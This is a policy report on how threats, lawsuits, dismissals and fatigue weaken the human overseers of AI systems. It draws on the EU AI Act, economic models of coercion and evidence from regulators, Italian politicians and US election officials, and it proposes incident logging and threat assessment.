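# Protecting the people who oversee AI from intimidation, exhaustion and attrition

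## Who oversees AI and how pressure on them weakens oversight

Human oversight of AI is the work of overseers, the people who check an AI system, or the company that develops it, and can report, block or correct what they find wrong. They work in oversight bodies, such as a hospital review team, an AI company's safety department, a testing organisation or a government agency. Laws and company policies depend on them to catch what technical safeguards miss.

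Overseers have employers, families and a limited number of hours a day in which they can work well. People can threaten, sue or dismiss them, or give them more work than anyone could do carefully, and some will leave. These pressures can reduce oversight capacity even when the rules stay the same. Oversight capacity here means how much competent checking a body can do, and is willing to act on, in a given period.

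### The people who do the checking

People who review individual AI outputs, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on a patient, work closest to the system. They can override the output or pass the problem to someone who can change the tool. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of review real-time oversight. It distinguishes this from systemic oversight, in which developers watch results over many cases and retrain or redesign the system, and from compliance oversight, in which an officer enforces law and contracts.

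Content moderators decide whether material posted online may stay up. Data labellers tag or grade the examples that developers use to train and test their models, for instance by marking an answer as dangerous. Neither group can usually change the policies it applies, and many of these workers are employed by contractors rather than by the company whose product they check.

Safety staff inside AI developers see models before release and can rebuild a safeguard or argue for a delay. The employer that pays their salaries decides whether to grant the delay.

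Outside evaluators test models or investigate incidents but do not work for the developer. Their main power is to report, and what they can report depends heavily on the developer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers largely decide what evaluators test, who pays and what the public learns. Developers have also withheld details of their models and set very short deadlines. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting independent evaluators with employee-like access before deployment, and there are already tensions over what those evaluators may publish. In the US, Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, from 2028. California has created an official designation for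 evaluation organisations but does not require companies to use a designated one.

Public bodies differ widely in what they can compel AI companies to do. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that its access depends on the companies' cooperation, not a legal duty. The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger powers. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it can inspect the premises of companies within its remit, order them to give access to their AI systems and explain them, and fine them.

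### Four conditions for effective oversight

In the summer of 2025 researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to work out what makes human oversight effective. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of that seminar, name four conditions. The definitions come from an earlier paper by several of the participants, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. In plain words:

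- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the system, the risk and the available remedies to see what needs doing. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Causal power: the overseer can change what happens. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does a right to object in a workplace where nobody acts on objections.
- Self-control: the overseer can settle on a course of action and follow it through. Someone badly short of sleep may lack this, and so may someone whose task is so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.
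- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to the interests of users and others.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, but an overseer must still meet all four conditions sufficiently to be effective. Someone who wants to weaken oversight therefore needs to undermine only one condition, and can choose the easiest.

The conditions can also fail without hostile pressure. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, describes the algorithm that the exams regulator Ofqual used to set British school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it lacked causal power from the start because it could not change how the algorithm was applied. Kalkar and colleagues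 describe a case in Michigan where state auditors lacked epistemic access. The auditors asked the unemployment agency for data on its automated system, but the agency depended on an outside developer for such requests and failed to supply complete and timely data, which impeded the audits.

Pressure on the people who oversee AI adds to these weaknesses. The examples below are invented, and each shows which condition fails first.

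| Pressure | Example | Condition damaged first |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | A stranger posts a reviewer's home address, and the reviewer approves the next borderline case | Fitting intentions |
| Lawsuits | An evaluator who fears a claim for damages drops the test most likely to embarrass the developer | Epistemic access |
| Dismissal | A safety researcher loses her job, and with it any say over a release | Causal power |
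| Fatigue | A reviewer at the end of a long shift sees a warning and clicks "accept" anyway | Self-control |
| Departures | The one investigator who remembers a developer's earlier fault takes a job elsewhere | Epistemic access |

Fear can keep people from intervening even without an explicit threat. The EDPS notes that operators may not override a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. Gaube and colleagues count willingness to act, including a person's tolerance for risk, among the preconditions of any intervention, and a threat raises the risk that the person has to tolerate.

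*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that real or perceived legal risk can lead evaluators to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. It proposes protecting them from liability for testing within an agreed scope and reporting through an agreed process. The paper argues from incentives and does not count such cases, which would be hard to do because a test that nobody ran leaves little trace. Dismissals are easier to see. The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, for reasons that the company and the researchers dispute.

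There is some quantitative evidence on fatigue. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Hallsworth cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers who use AI, in which a high degree of oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue. These were ordinary employees supervising their own tools, so the figure is weak evidence of how tired a full-time overseer gets. Sterz and colleagues expect exhaustion to undermine epistemic access, fitting intentions and self-control. However, they reason from general psychology and say that some of the links they draw between causes and conditions still need considerable empirical research.

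Blame also puts strain on overseers. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who lacks knowledge, power or self-control is not morally responsible for the outcome. Organisations may blame that person anyway, and Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for designers' or managers' failures. Overseers who expect this have a good reason to look for other work.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

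The EU's AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, contains a well-known legal duty of human oversight. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

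- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer in place of one's own check;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide against using the system;
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Policing, migration, border control and asylum can be exempt where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

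A second provision covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the result as a division of labour in which the provider is responsible for designing the system and the deployer for organising its oversight.

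Neither article contains a rule on working hours, cases per shift, minimum time per decision, psychological care, or protection against threats and dismissal. "Necessary support" in Article 26 could cover some of these, but the article does not define the term and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, subject to other law that binds them. Hallsworth writes that the Act does not specify whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job. He is wrong about skills, which Article 26 covers. He has a point about motivation, since Sterz and colleagues found little direct equivalent of fitting intentions in the Act, because the law deals with actions and not with what people want. The Act addresses attention only in the clause on automation bias.

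Article 14 also applies only to oversight of high-risk systems during use. It does not cover regulators, outside evaluators, or safety researchers who study unreleased models.

The two articles also do not bind anyone yet. The 2026 amendment set new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and border control, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

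### Intimidation and legitimate accountability

In this report, intimidation means inflicting or threatening personal harm on overseers to change what they decide, outside the channels meant for correcting their decisions. Wearing down means that overseers lose attention, health or will because of the work itself or long pressure, whether or not anyone intends it. Attrition means that staff resign, are dismissed or retire early faster than a body can replace their experience. One often leads to another. For example, a year of hostile messages may exhaust overseers who never gave in to any one of them, until they resign.

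Much unwelcome pressure is none of these. Overseers make mistakes, and some are biased. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. The university has to be able to identify and remove that person. Bias can also be subtler. Kalkar and colleagues report that many AI evaluators share social circles and schools of thought with the staff of the companies they assess, which could leave whole kinds of harm unexamined. An oversight body that nobody can criticise, audit or overrule is dangerous even if it resists threats well.

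Legitimate accountability uses known channels and addresses the decision. It may be tiresome for overseers, but it lets others find their mistakes. Before the AI Office rules that a company has broken the law, for example, it must send the company its preliminary findings. The company may see the file, subject to limits on confidential material, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar for outside evaluators. The company would answer the findings in writing, evaluators who had no part in the original work would examine technical disputes, and unresolved points would stay visible in the record. Evaluators who mishandled trade secrets could lose their official standing.

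Intimidation is hardest to identify when it uses a legitimate process, such as a lawsuit or a dismissal. A company can file a hopeless claim against an individual evaluator because defending it will take her a year and use up her savings. An employer may dismiss an evaluator for a real breach of policy that it would have overlooked in someone more agreeable. A useful test is whether a colleague who did the same thing, but whose findings pleased the company or employer, would have been treated the same way. This test will not settle every case, because it often needs evidence that only the employer or the claimant holds.

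Even fair accountability can weaken oversight. Sterz and colleagues think that having to justify their conduct can make overseers more careful, but can also lead them to let bad outputs through if every override requires a report and accepting the output requires none. Asking for reasons for a sample of acceptances too would reduce this imbalance.

### What other fields can and cannot show

AI oversight is new, few people do it, and much of it happens under confidentiality agreements, so nobody has decades of staff records from AI evaluation offices. There is better evidence on content moderators, the staff of long-established regulatory agencies, and election officials, whom researchers surveyed about threats as recently as 2026.

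Findings from other fields about how people respond to pressure should carry over best to AI oversight. Fear of reprisal, tiredness after hours of checking and the loss of know-how when veterans leave do not depend much on whether people are reviewing a ballot count, a video or a language model. Measures that protect the person or change the job, such as legal defence or a limit on daily caseload, therefore have a fair chance of working in AI oversight too.

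The share of election officials who receive threats cannot be used to estimate the share of AI evaluators who will. Election officials serve a named locality and face angry members of the public, mostly around a vote. An AI evaluator may be unknown to the public but face a few very rich companies all year. Those companies may control her access to the models and be her most likely next employers, since Kalkar and colleagues find that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with company staff. The comparison with elections may therefore understate the danger from employers and funders and overstate the danger from strangers, at least until AI evaluators become better known. Moderators and agency inspectors also differ from AI evaluators. Moderators review large volumes of disturbing material, which only some AI testing involves, and inspectors usually have statutory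 powers and civil service protections that a small private evaluator lacks.

No real AI oversight body has a long enough record to calculate with, so the example here is an invented public AI evaluation office with 40 staff: 24 evaluators, 8 lawyers and investigators, 4 managers and 4 support staff. Suppose three evaluators leave and the office hires three beginners to replace them. It again has 24 evaluators, but one in eight is now a beginner. If the three who left were the only ones who knew how to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, the office can no longer run that test, even though every post is filled.

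## Estimating what a threat can buy

Threatening an overseer takes resources, carrying out the threat takes more, and the attempt may fail. Anyone considering a threat has to weigh this against the value of the decision they want. Economists have modelled this choice when the targets are judges, mayors and regulators, and their models help identify which protections would make a threat not worth making. The evidence behind the models comes from guerrillas, the Mafia and electricity companies, not from AI oversight.

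### The smallest prize worth an attempt

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models a pressure group that wants a favour from an official who can grant it. The title means "silver or lead?", the choice between a bribe and a bullet that Colombian drug cartels gave judges and officials. The favour is worth π to the group, which offers a bribe b and threatens a punishment p if the official refuses. The punishment can be violence, a lawsuit, a smear campaign or anything else that hurts the official.

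The official earns a wage w. Giving in costs the official c, which can stand for a bad conscience, the trouble of keeping the deal secret or the risk of detection. An official who gives in ends up with w + b − c, and one who refuses ends up with w − p. The official therefore gives in when

w + b − c ≥ w − p

The wage cancels out, which leaves b ≥ c − p. Each unit of threatened harm saves the group one unit of bribe. The group offers exactly c − p, because paying more would gain it nothing.

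With probability 1 − γ, an official cannot give in, perhaps because a superior or a journalist is watching, or because the official is incorruptible. The group cannot tell in advance which officials these are, so it makes everyone the same offer and then has to punish those who refuse.

A bribe of size b costs the group βΦ(b) to deliver, and a punishment of size p costs it ρΨ(p) to carry out. Φ and Ψ are cost curves that start at zero and grow steeper, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. Stricter financial monitoring raises β, and better policing raises ρ. The group pays the bribe only if the official accepts, and pays for the punishment only if the official refuses. Its expected profit is

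γ[π − βΦ(c − p)] − (1 − γ)ρΨ(p)

The group's best threat, p*, is the point where a slightly harsher threat would add as much to the expected cost of punishing as it would save in bribes. With Φ′ and Ψ′ for the slopes of the two curves, that is

γβΦ′(c − p*) = (1 − γ)ρΨ′(p*)

Setting the profit to zero and solving for π gives the smallest prize worth the attempt:

π̄ = ((1 − γ)/γ)·ρΨ(p*) + βΦ(c − p*)

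A group with less than π̄ to gain would lose money on average, so it stays away.

Suppose c = 10, γ = 0.5 and β = ρ = 1, and both cost curves are x²/2. The slope of x²/2 is x, so the condition for the best threat becomes 10 − p* = p*. The group threatens harm of 5 and offers a bribe of 5. The threshold is 12.5 + 12.5 = 25. A group that could only bribe would have to offer the full 10, at a cost of 50. The table adds protective changes, each applied separately to the case with bribes and threats.

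| Case | Threatened harm, as the official feels it | Bribe | Smallest prize worth an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes only | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Bribes and threats | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Punishing costs the group twice as much (ρ = 2) | 3.3 | 6.7 | 33.3 |
| The official feels only half of any harm | 2 | 8 | 40 |
| Giving in costs the official 12, not 10 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Only one official in five can give in (γ = 0.2) | 2 | 8 | 40 |

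Reducing the harm an official feels does more here than doubling the cost of punishment. Dal Bó and colleagues mention a variant in which a strong official feels only part of any harm. If an employer halves the damage by paying for a lawyer and home security, the group has to punish twice as hard for the same effect, which costs four times as much with these cost curves.

Measures that make giving in worse for the overseer, such as audits that detect bad decisions, deter groups with little to gain. But the remaining groups threaten more harm, 6 instead of 5.

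The size of these effects depends heavily on the cost curves, which are invented. If a bribe cost its face value and a punishment still cost x²/2, access to threats would lower the threshold only from 10 to 9.5. The directions of the effects are more reliable because they follow from the general model.

The prize may be the bigger problem for AI oversight, because releasing a major model on schedule could be worth far more to its developer than anything in the table. With a prize of 1,000, the group would make an attempt in every row. Its threat would be no harsher than with a prize of 50, since p* does not depend on π, and it would succeed with probability γ. Only the last row has a lower chance of success, one in five instead of one in two. An oversight body in this position gains most from making an overseer unable to deliver the favour, for example by having a second reader see the same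 test results, or from spreading the decision over a panel so that no single person can grant the whole prize.

The model also implies that attack counts can understate how well threats work. Because the group never punishes officials who give in, it would carry out many attacks on an office full of stubborn officials and none on an office where everyone yields.

### Who applies for the post

Before the group makes any offer, people in the model decide whether to apply for the post. Each person's ability equals what they could earn in the private sector, and people apply if the post is worth at least that much to them. The recruiter picks the most able applicant. If the wage is 100 and nobody exerts pressure, the post goes to someone with ability 100.

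An active group that threatens harm of 5 reduces the value of the post to 95. Officials who plan to take the bribe are no better off than honest ones, because the bribe of 5 offsets only half of the 10 they lose by giving in. People who could earn more than 95 elsewhere therefore do not apply. In a model with bribes alone, the bribe offsets the whole loss and the quality of applicants does not fall.

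A higher wage would bring more capable people back, but Dal Bó and colleagues point out that compensating officials for violent threats could be very expensive, and that restricting the pressure may be cheaper. They also describe a possible vicious circle. Weak officials enforce the law badly, which makes threats easier to use, and the threats deter the next generation of capable applicants. A temporary crackdown strong enough to break the circle could have lasting benefits.

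There is some evidence for this effect on recruitment. *Organized Crime, Violence, and Politics* (Alesina, Piccolo and Pinotti, 2018) cites three studies which found that Italian politicians in areas controlled by criminal organisations had poorer earning prospects outside politics. But earnings are a crude measure of ability, and the model leaves out motives such as belief in the work, which already leads some AI evaluators to accept lower pay than a developer would offer.

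### Threats against honest officials

An earlier model, in *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003), contains no bribes. Every policymaker is honest, and the model leaves out the decision to enter public life. Without pressure groups, the wish for re-election is enough to make policymakers choose good policies in all circumstances. Once a group can harass them, they do so only in some circumstances, and honest, able leaders may put off reforms that the public needs.

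Screening out corrupt candidates achieves nothing where nobody is corrupt. Dal Bó and Di Tella instead suggest making pressure more expensive and office more rewarding. They also say that a rational public may choose to ignore hostile reports about a politician's private life, which would make smears much less effective. An oversight body could likewise ignore such reports about its staff when deciding whose contract to renew.

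Di Tella told the economics site ProMarket that he knew several good people in government who took no money and still could not deliver good regulation. They thought about how they and their families might suffer, and avoided hurting powerful interests. He had also seen parties leave reformers to face later attacks alone.

The 2006 paper describes a case of threats without bribes. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC threatened to kidnap or assassinate 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors unless they resigned. Two months later two mayors were dead and 222 of the 463, or 48%, had resigned. A former guerrilla called it a "tremendously cheap and efficient tactic". Nobody can say how many would have resigned anyway, but so many resignations in two months are hard to explain without the threats. FARC had shown that it would kill, so the 48% is not an estimate of what a lawsuit or an online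 campaign would achieve against an AI evaluator.

### Regulators who avoid complaints

Regulators may also yield to an interest group that offers no money and threatens only truthful criticism. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, Leaver (2009) models regulators who want to do a good job but also to look competent to future employers and professional peers. "Minimal squawk" means making the decisions that provoke the least complaint.

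In the model, a regulated company has low or high costs with equal probability, and only the company knows which. The regulator should be tough on prices if costs are low and generous if they are high. It sees imperfect evidence of the costs, which able regulators read more accurately than less able ones. Before the regulator decides, the company commits to publicising the regulator's mistakes that hurt the company and keeping quiet about those in its favour.

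Suppose that able regulators are right 90% of the time and less able ones 60%, and that onlookers initially see a 50% chance that a regulator is able. If onlookers expect every regulator to follow the evidence, a tough decision raises their estimate to 60% if it proves right and lowers it to 20% if it proves wrong. A generous decision leaves it at 50%, because nobody finds out whether it was right. A less able regulator who makes a tough decision can expect an average estimate of 44% (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20%), so a generous decision is better for her reputation. An able regulator can expect 56% from a tough decision, so she has no reputational reason to be generous.

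If less able regulators care enough about their reputation, they are therefore sometimes generous when the evidence favours toughness. They cannot always be generous, because onlookers would then treat any tough decision as proof of ability, which would give these regulators a reason to be tough again. The bias disappears if the company exposes every mistake, including those in its favour, because regulators can no longer hide a mistake by being generous.

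Leaver tested this idea on US state utility commissions, which regulate electricity prices. When a company's costs fall, it can keep the gain until someone opens a formal review of its rates. Commissioners serve fixed terms. If commissioners worry about their next job, longer terms should make them more willing to open reviews when costs are falling, because they won't have to look for one as soon. If companies bribe them, longer terms should have the opposite effect, because both sides have more time to build the trust a corrupt deal needs.

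The working paper of the same title, Leaver (2007), covers 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Five of those states changed the length of their commissioners' terms, and the average term there fell from 6.6 to 4.8 years. The share of companies facing a new review fell from 64% to 5% in those five states and from 57% to 25% in states that kept long terms throughout. The difference between the two falls, 26 percentage points, is in the direction the squawk model predicts but only weakly significant.

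Regressions that control for other differences between states and companies give a smaller effect. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the probability of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points where operating costs had fallen most and zero where they had risen most. Each additional year in the term was also associated with household prices about 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour lower.

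Leaver converts this into a saving of about $20 per household a year. That assumes a household uses roughly 30,800 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which seems far too high. At 10,000 kilowatt-hours, the saving would be about $7.

The results count clearly against the bribery explanation, since longer terms never reduced the number of reviews. They support the squawk explanation less firmly, because commissioners with longer terms may hold more reviews as a result of knowing their job better. Leaver answers that reviews dropped as soon as a state shortened its terms, before anyone could have lost experience, but she did not track individual commissioners. The yearbooks she used also do not consistently record whether the commission or the company asked for a review. Companies ask for reviews to raise prices, so the lower prices under longer terms suggest that companies did not request the extra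 reviews.

None of this justifies jobs for life, as Leaver warns. *Oust the Louse*, a study of how utility commissioners leave office, found that ousting them appears to lower later electricity prices. The two findings are compatible if longer terms free good commissioners from worry but also keep bad ones in place.

An AI evaluator on a two-year contract, who may next apply for work at the company she is testing, resembles the regulator in Leaver's model. The developer knows the AI better than she does and can publicise a false alarm while staying silent about a danger she missed. However, a missed danger can also cause a public incident, which would reduce the bias towards leniency. Longer contracts should help, and so should Leaver's other proposals, which are independent audits that publicise good decisions as well as mistakes, and support for groups with an interest in exposing errors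 in the company's favour. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013) count 33 US states that have created something similar for electricity, in the form of publicly funded consumer advocates who can intervene in rate reviews and appeal against the decisions.

### What officials did under pressure

Sicily provides some of the best evidence that violence against some politicians changes what others do. Alesina and colleagues counted references to the Mafia and similar organisations in 8,833 speeches by 318 members of parliament elected there between 1948 and 2008. They treated these references as a sign that a politician was willing to oppose organised crime, since nobody praised it in parliament.

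Mafia murders in the year before an election generally led members of parliament to talk about the Mafia more, but murders of people linked to parties or trade unions had the opposite effect. With the total number of murders held constant, each additional political victim was associated with about 0.14 fewer mentions of the Mafia per 1,000 words over the following parliament, against an average of 0.53. The drop appeared larger among left-wing members, who were the likeliest targets. Comparing speeches by the same person in the same year gave a similar pattern for the left, though with weaker statistical support, so a change in who sat in parliament does not explain all of the drop. The data cover speeches rather than votes, but many members spoke less about the Mafia even though they had only seen what happened to others.

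Pressure through lawful channels can also spread to people who are not its target. In 2016 a lenient sentence for a Stanford athlete convicted of sexual assault led to a campaign for a recall election, in which voters could remove the judge before his term ended. Gordon and Yntiso (2022), in *Incentive Effects of Recall Elections*, examined sentencing in six California counties and found that the campaign was associated with a large, sudden increase in severity. They point out on the Journal of Politics blog that a recall campaign may change other officeholders' expectations in ways its supporters did not foresee. The judges became harsher because the complaint was about leniency. An AI evaluator attacked for blocking a useful product might move towards approval, while one attacked after an accident might start blocking harmless products.

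Better pay makes officials harder to bribe, but it can put them in more danger. Italian law gives mayors of towns with more than 5,000 residents a salary 28.6% higher than that of mayors just below the line, and other members of the town's executive get an even larger percentage increase. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) compares towns on either side of that line. The better-paid executives ran cleaner procurement, for example by inviting more firms to bid. They were also 6.3 percentage points more likely to suffer criminal attacks, according to *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (2026), the American Economic Association's summary of the published study. Town councillors, whose pay does not rise at the line, did not suffer more attacks.

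The same mayors improved their procurement after the rise, so the money seems to have changed behaviour and not just attracted better candidates. This should not happen in the basic 2006 model, because the wage cancels out. Pulejo and Querubín suggest that a modest bribe matters less to someone with a decent salary, and Italian bribes in municipal cases were typically only €2,000 to €3,000. The result resembles the row of the table in which officials lose more by giving in and the groups that remain use harsher threats. The effects subside after three years, according to the abstract of the published version, Pulejo and Querubín (2025). Because higher salaries may bring harsher threats, an oversight body that raises pay to resist influence should fund security at the same time.

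Officials' accounts of themselves are weaker evidence. ComplexDiscovery, a trade site for legal professionals, reported on a US judge who said that threats had not changed the substance of her daily work, although she was constantly aware of who might be watching. She may well be right about her own decisions. But Leaver's less able regulators could also sincerely say that leniency seemed wiser in a doubtful case.

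### Credibility, named deciders and bargaining power

The 2003 and 2006 models assume that the group will carry out its threats. This is a strong assumption, because punishing an official after a refusal costs money and does not change the decision. A group with only one favour to ask would do better to leave the official alone after a refusal, and an official who understands this can ignore the threat.

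*Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) models a group that deals with several officials in turn. Each official sees what happened to the earlier ones and thinks there is some chance that the group always punishes refusals. Punishing one official sustains that belief and makes the next official cheaper to influence. The group can profit from a reputation for punishing refusals with as few as two officials. In a worked example with ten officials, the group would be certain to punish a refusal by any of the first six. After that, its threats become less believable and it has to pay larger bribes.

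A developer that expects to face the same evaluation office for years fits this model better than a member of the public with a single grievance. Such a developer has most to gain from making an example of someone early on, so an office should have legal and security support ready before its first contested finding. The office can also build a reputation for visibly defending every member of staff. The model doesn't account for this, or for people who punish out of anger regardless of what they gain.

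Threats are also more believable when the person making them risks little by carrying them out. A study of threats against US federal judges, described by NYU Law, found that federal law prohibits threats of violence, the publication of judges' personal information and false emergency calls to their homes, but prosecutions are rare, so ρ is low in the model.

The group also has to know whom to threaten. Court rulings usually carry a judge's name, which makes this easy. Parker, Spector and colleagues (2025), in *These judges ruled against Trump. Then their families came under attack*, found that the families of at least 11 federal judges had faced threats and harassment after rulings against the Trump administration. These threats came too late to affect the rulings that provoked them, but they could influence later rulings by the same judges or others.

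Being well known can also protect a person. Bocconi University's *The Mafia Only Threatens During Election Cycles* reports that none of the documented attacks on Italian politicians targeted national figures, presumably because attacking a famous person attracts attention. Local officials were known to the people who wanted something from them but not to the wider public. Many AI evaluators are in the same position. Leaving their names out of published reports would protect them from strangers but do little to protect them from the developer.

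Finally, the 2006 model gives the group all the bargaining power: the group makes one offer, which the official can only accept or refuse. Dal Bó and colleagues say their results also hold if the official has some bargaining power. An official who can negotiate gets a larger bribe, which makes the attempt more expensive and raises the threshold. The model also assumes that the group knows exactly how much the official would lose by giving in. A group that has to guess may offer too little and then have to carry out the punishment it threatened.

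Real officials can also make the threat public. According to the paper, a smear or a lawsuit can backfire because it may suggest that the target is honest, but it remains effective if the public cannot tell who is behind it. Going public is therefore more likely to help an overseer who can show where the pressure came from, which is easier if she kept the messages and reported the first one.

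## Recording and reducing threats and harassment

An office can protect its staff only from threats it knows about. US election administration provides unusually good evidence on how many threats people receive and how many they don't report. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, has surveyed local election officials every year since 2021. It argues for more public spending on election security, so it isn't neutral, but it publishes its methods and has corrected its own figures.

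### What election officials report

For the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026*, researchers emailed 8,760 officials between 27 January and 26 February 2026, and 834 answered. The researchers weighted the answers by region and size of jurisdiction, so if few officials from small towns replied, each of their answers counted for more. Of those surveyed, 32% said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job, compared with 38% in the 2025 survey.

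The survey counts any demeaning or offensive comment that upsets the person who hears it as abuse, while a threat must communicate an intention to cause harm. The Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026) reports that only 14% had received a threat, 65% of them in person. *Local Election Official Survey Shows We Have More Work to Do* (2026), from CSSE, a committee of election and police leaders, adds that 74% of in-person threats happened at election offices, 35% at polling sites and 6% at homes. The 6% represents only about five respondents.

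In the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey* (2024), 62% of the 105 officials who had received threats had received one in person, 53% by phone, 33% by email, 31% through social media and 24% by post. An office that monitors only its email would therefore miss many threats.

About 9.5% of the invited officials answered in 2026, which limits what anyone can conclude. About 267 respondents, roughly a third, reported mistreatment. If none of the 7,926 officials who did not answer had experienced any, the share among everyone invited would be 3%. If all of them had, it would be 94%. The published margin of error of 3 percentage points covers only random sampling error and assumes that people who answered resemble those who did not. Weighting cannot remove the bias that arises if officials with bad experiences are more likely to reply. If they were twice as likely to answer as their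 colleagues, the true share would be about 19%. If they were half as likely, perhaps because they were tired of the subject, it would be about 48%. The survey does establish that hundreds of officials have been mistreated, but the estimate of a third depends on who replied.

Comparisons between years are safer if the same kinds of people answer each time. The response rate was similar in the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2025* (2025), and a six-point fall is more than sampling luck would usually produce, but it doesn't show that the job became safer. The 2024 question was whether officials had *ever* experienced threats, harassment or abuse. If later surveys kept that wording, the figure covers officials' whole careers and can fall when those who suffered abuse leave and newcomers replace them. The Brennan Center also reweighted its 2024 data after finding an error, which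 lowered that year's figure from 38% to 36%.

More than half of the 2026 respondents worried that threats and harassment would make it harder to keep or recruit election workers, though this figure doesn't show how many workers actually left.

### The November 2026 midterms

In October 2026, officials in Louisiana and Oklahoma reported letters containing white powder. Votebeat's *More than 100 suspicious letters sent to election officials* (2026) cites three officials who had heard from investigators that more than 100 letters had gone out nationwide. By Election Day, 3 November, federal authorities had charged an Oklahoma man with mailing hundreds of letters before the 2024 and 2026 elections, according to PBS News' *Man charged with mailing hundreds of letters containing powder to officials* (2026).

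*Oklahoma man charged with mailing threats, substances to election officials nationwide* (Johnson, 2026) describes how investigators found the suspect. Records linked to the letters' return address led to a prepaid phone from a Walmart in Oklahoma City. Surveillance video showed the buyer driving away in a car registered to the suspect. The first letters had arrived in September 2024, so officials in nearly every state had been opening suspicious mail for up to two years before anyone faced charges.

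Threats on Election Day were limited, according to *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026), but a bomb threat briefly moved voting outdoors at an Ohio polling place. This same-day report cannot include threats that officials told nobody about.

Some of the pressure on election officials came from the federal government. *Days before midterms, DOJ sends another warning of criminal prosecution* (Huseman, 2026) reports that the Justice Department wrote to all 50 states warning of criminal penalties for failing to preserve election records, just after a federal judge had told the administration to stop threatening election officials. Experts questioned the timing, though a reminder to keep records can be ordinary law enforcement. *The Trump administration's threats to prosecute election officials have stoked fear* (Nissenbaum,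 2026) describes court filings in which officials expressed fear and anxiety, and visits by federal agents who pressed election offices to set aside ballots. Most protective procedures rely on the authorities to help the person under threat. An oversight body also needs a plan for when the authorities are the source of the pressure, starting with a lawyer who does not work for them.

### Logging incidents and assessing threats

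The basic tool is one incident log for the whole office. Several people may each receive a single message that seems too minor to mention, and only someone who sees all the messages can tell that they come from the same sender. Repeated contact is common. The Justice Department's *Readout of Election Threats Task Force Briefing with Election Officials and Workers* summarises the first year of a federal task force set up in 2021 to investigate threats against election workers. In half of the investigations that identified a sender, that person had contacted the victim more than once.

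Before the midterms, the FBI (2026) asked people reporting threats to include screenshots, names, dates and locations. An AI oversight body should also log which decision was pending, because a threat made two days before a release decision may be an attempt to change it. The log should also include how the body responded and who told the person concerned. Criticism of a finding, however rude, should go in the ordinary complaints system, because otherwise the log will become a list of the body's critics.

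A log takes little staff time. Suppose the 40 staff of the example office record five incidents a week between them, and each incident takes 15 minutes to enter and 15 minutes for a colleague to assess. The log would then take 130 hours a year, less than a tenth of a full-time job. The evidence that logging helps is indirect. In a 2024 survey, about a quarter of election officials said they had set up a system since the 2020 elections for sharing information with the police, but the survey does not show whether this made their offices safer.

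Threat assessment means judging how likely a sender is to act, whether or not the message is a crime. A polite letter that mentions the school an evaluator's children attend may be legal. It may still be much more worrying than "I will kill you all" from someone on another continent, who may be breaking the law but pose little danger. An assessor therefore looks for signs that the sender is putting in effort or moving closer to acting, such as repeated contact, growing anger, knowledge of the target's routine, a named date, travel, or access to weapons.

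In its first year the task force reviewed more than 1,000 hostile contacts, and only about 11% met the threshold for a federal criminal investigation. The office has to handle the rest itself. A small office can train two people to assess threats, so that one is always available and neither has to judge threats against herself. It can also arrange for a police specialist to take the hard cases. The Brennan Center did not ask about threat assessment in 2024, so its surveys cannot show whether threat assessment works for election offices.
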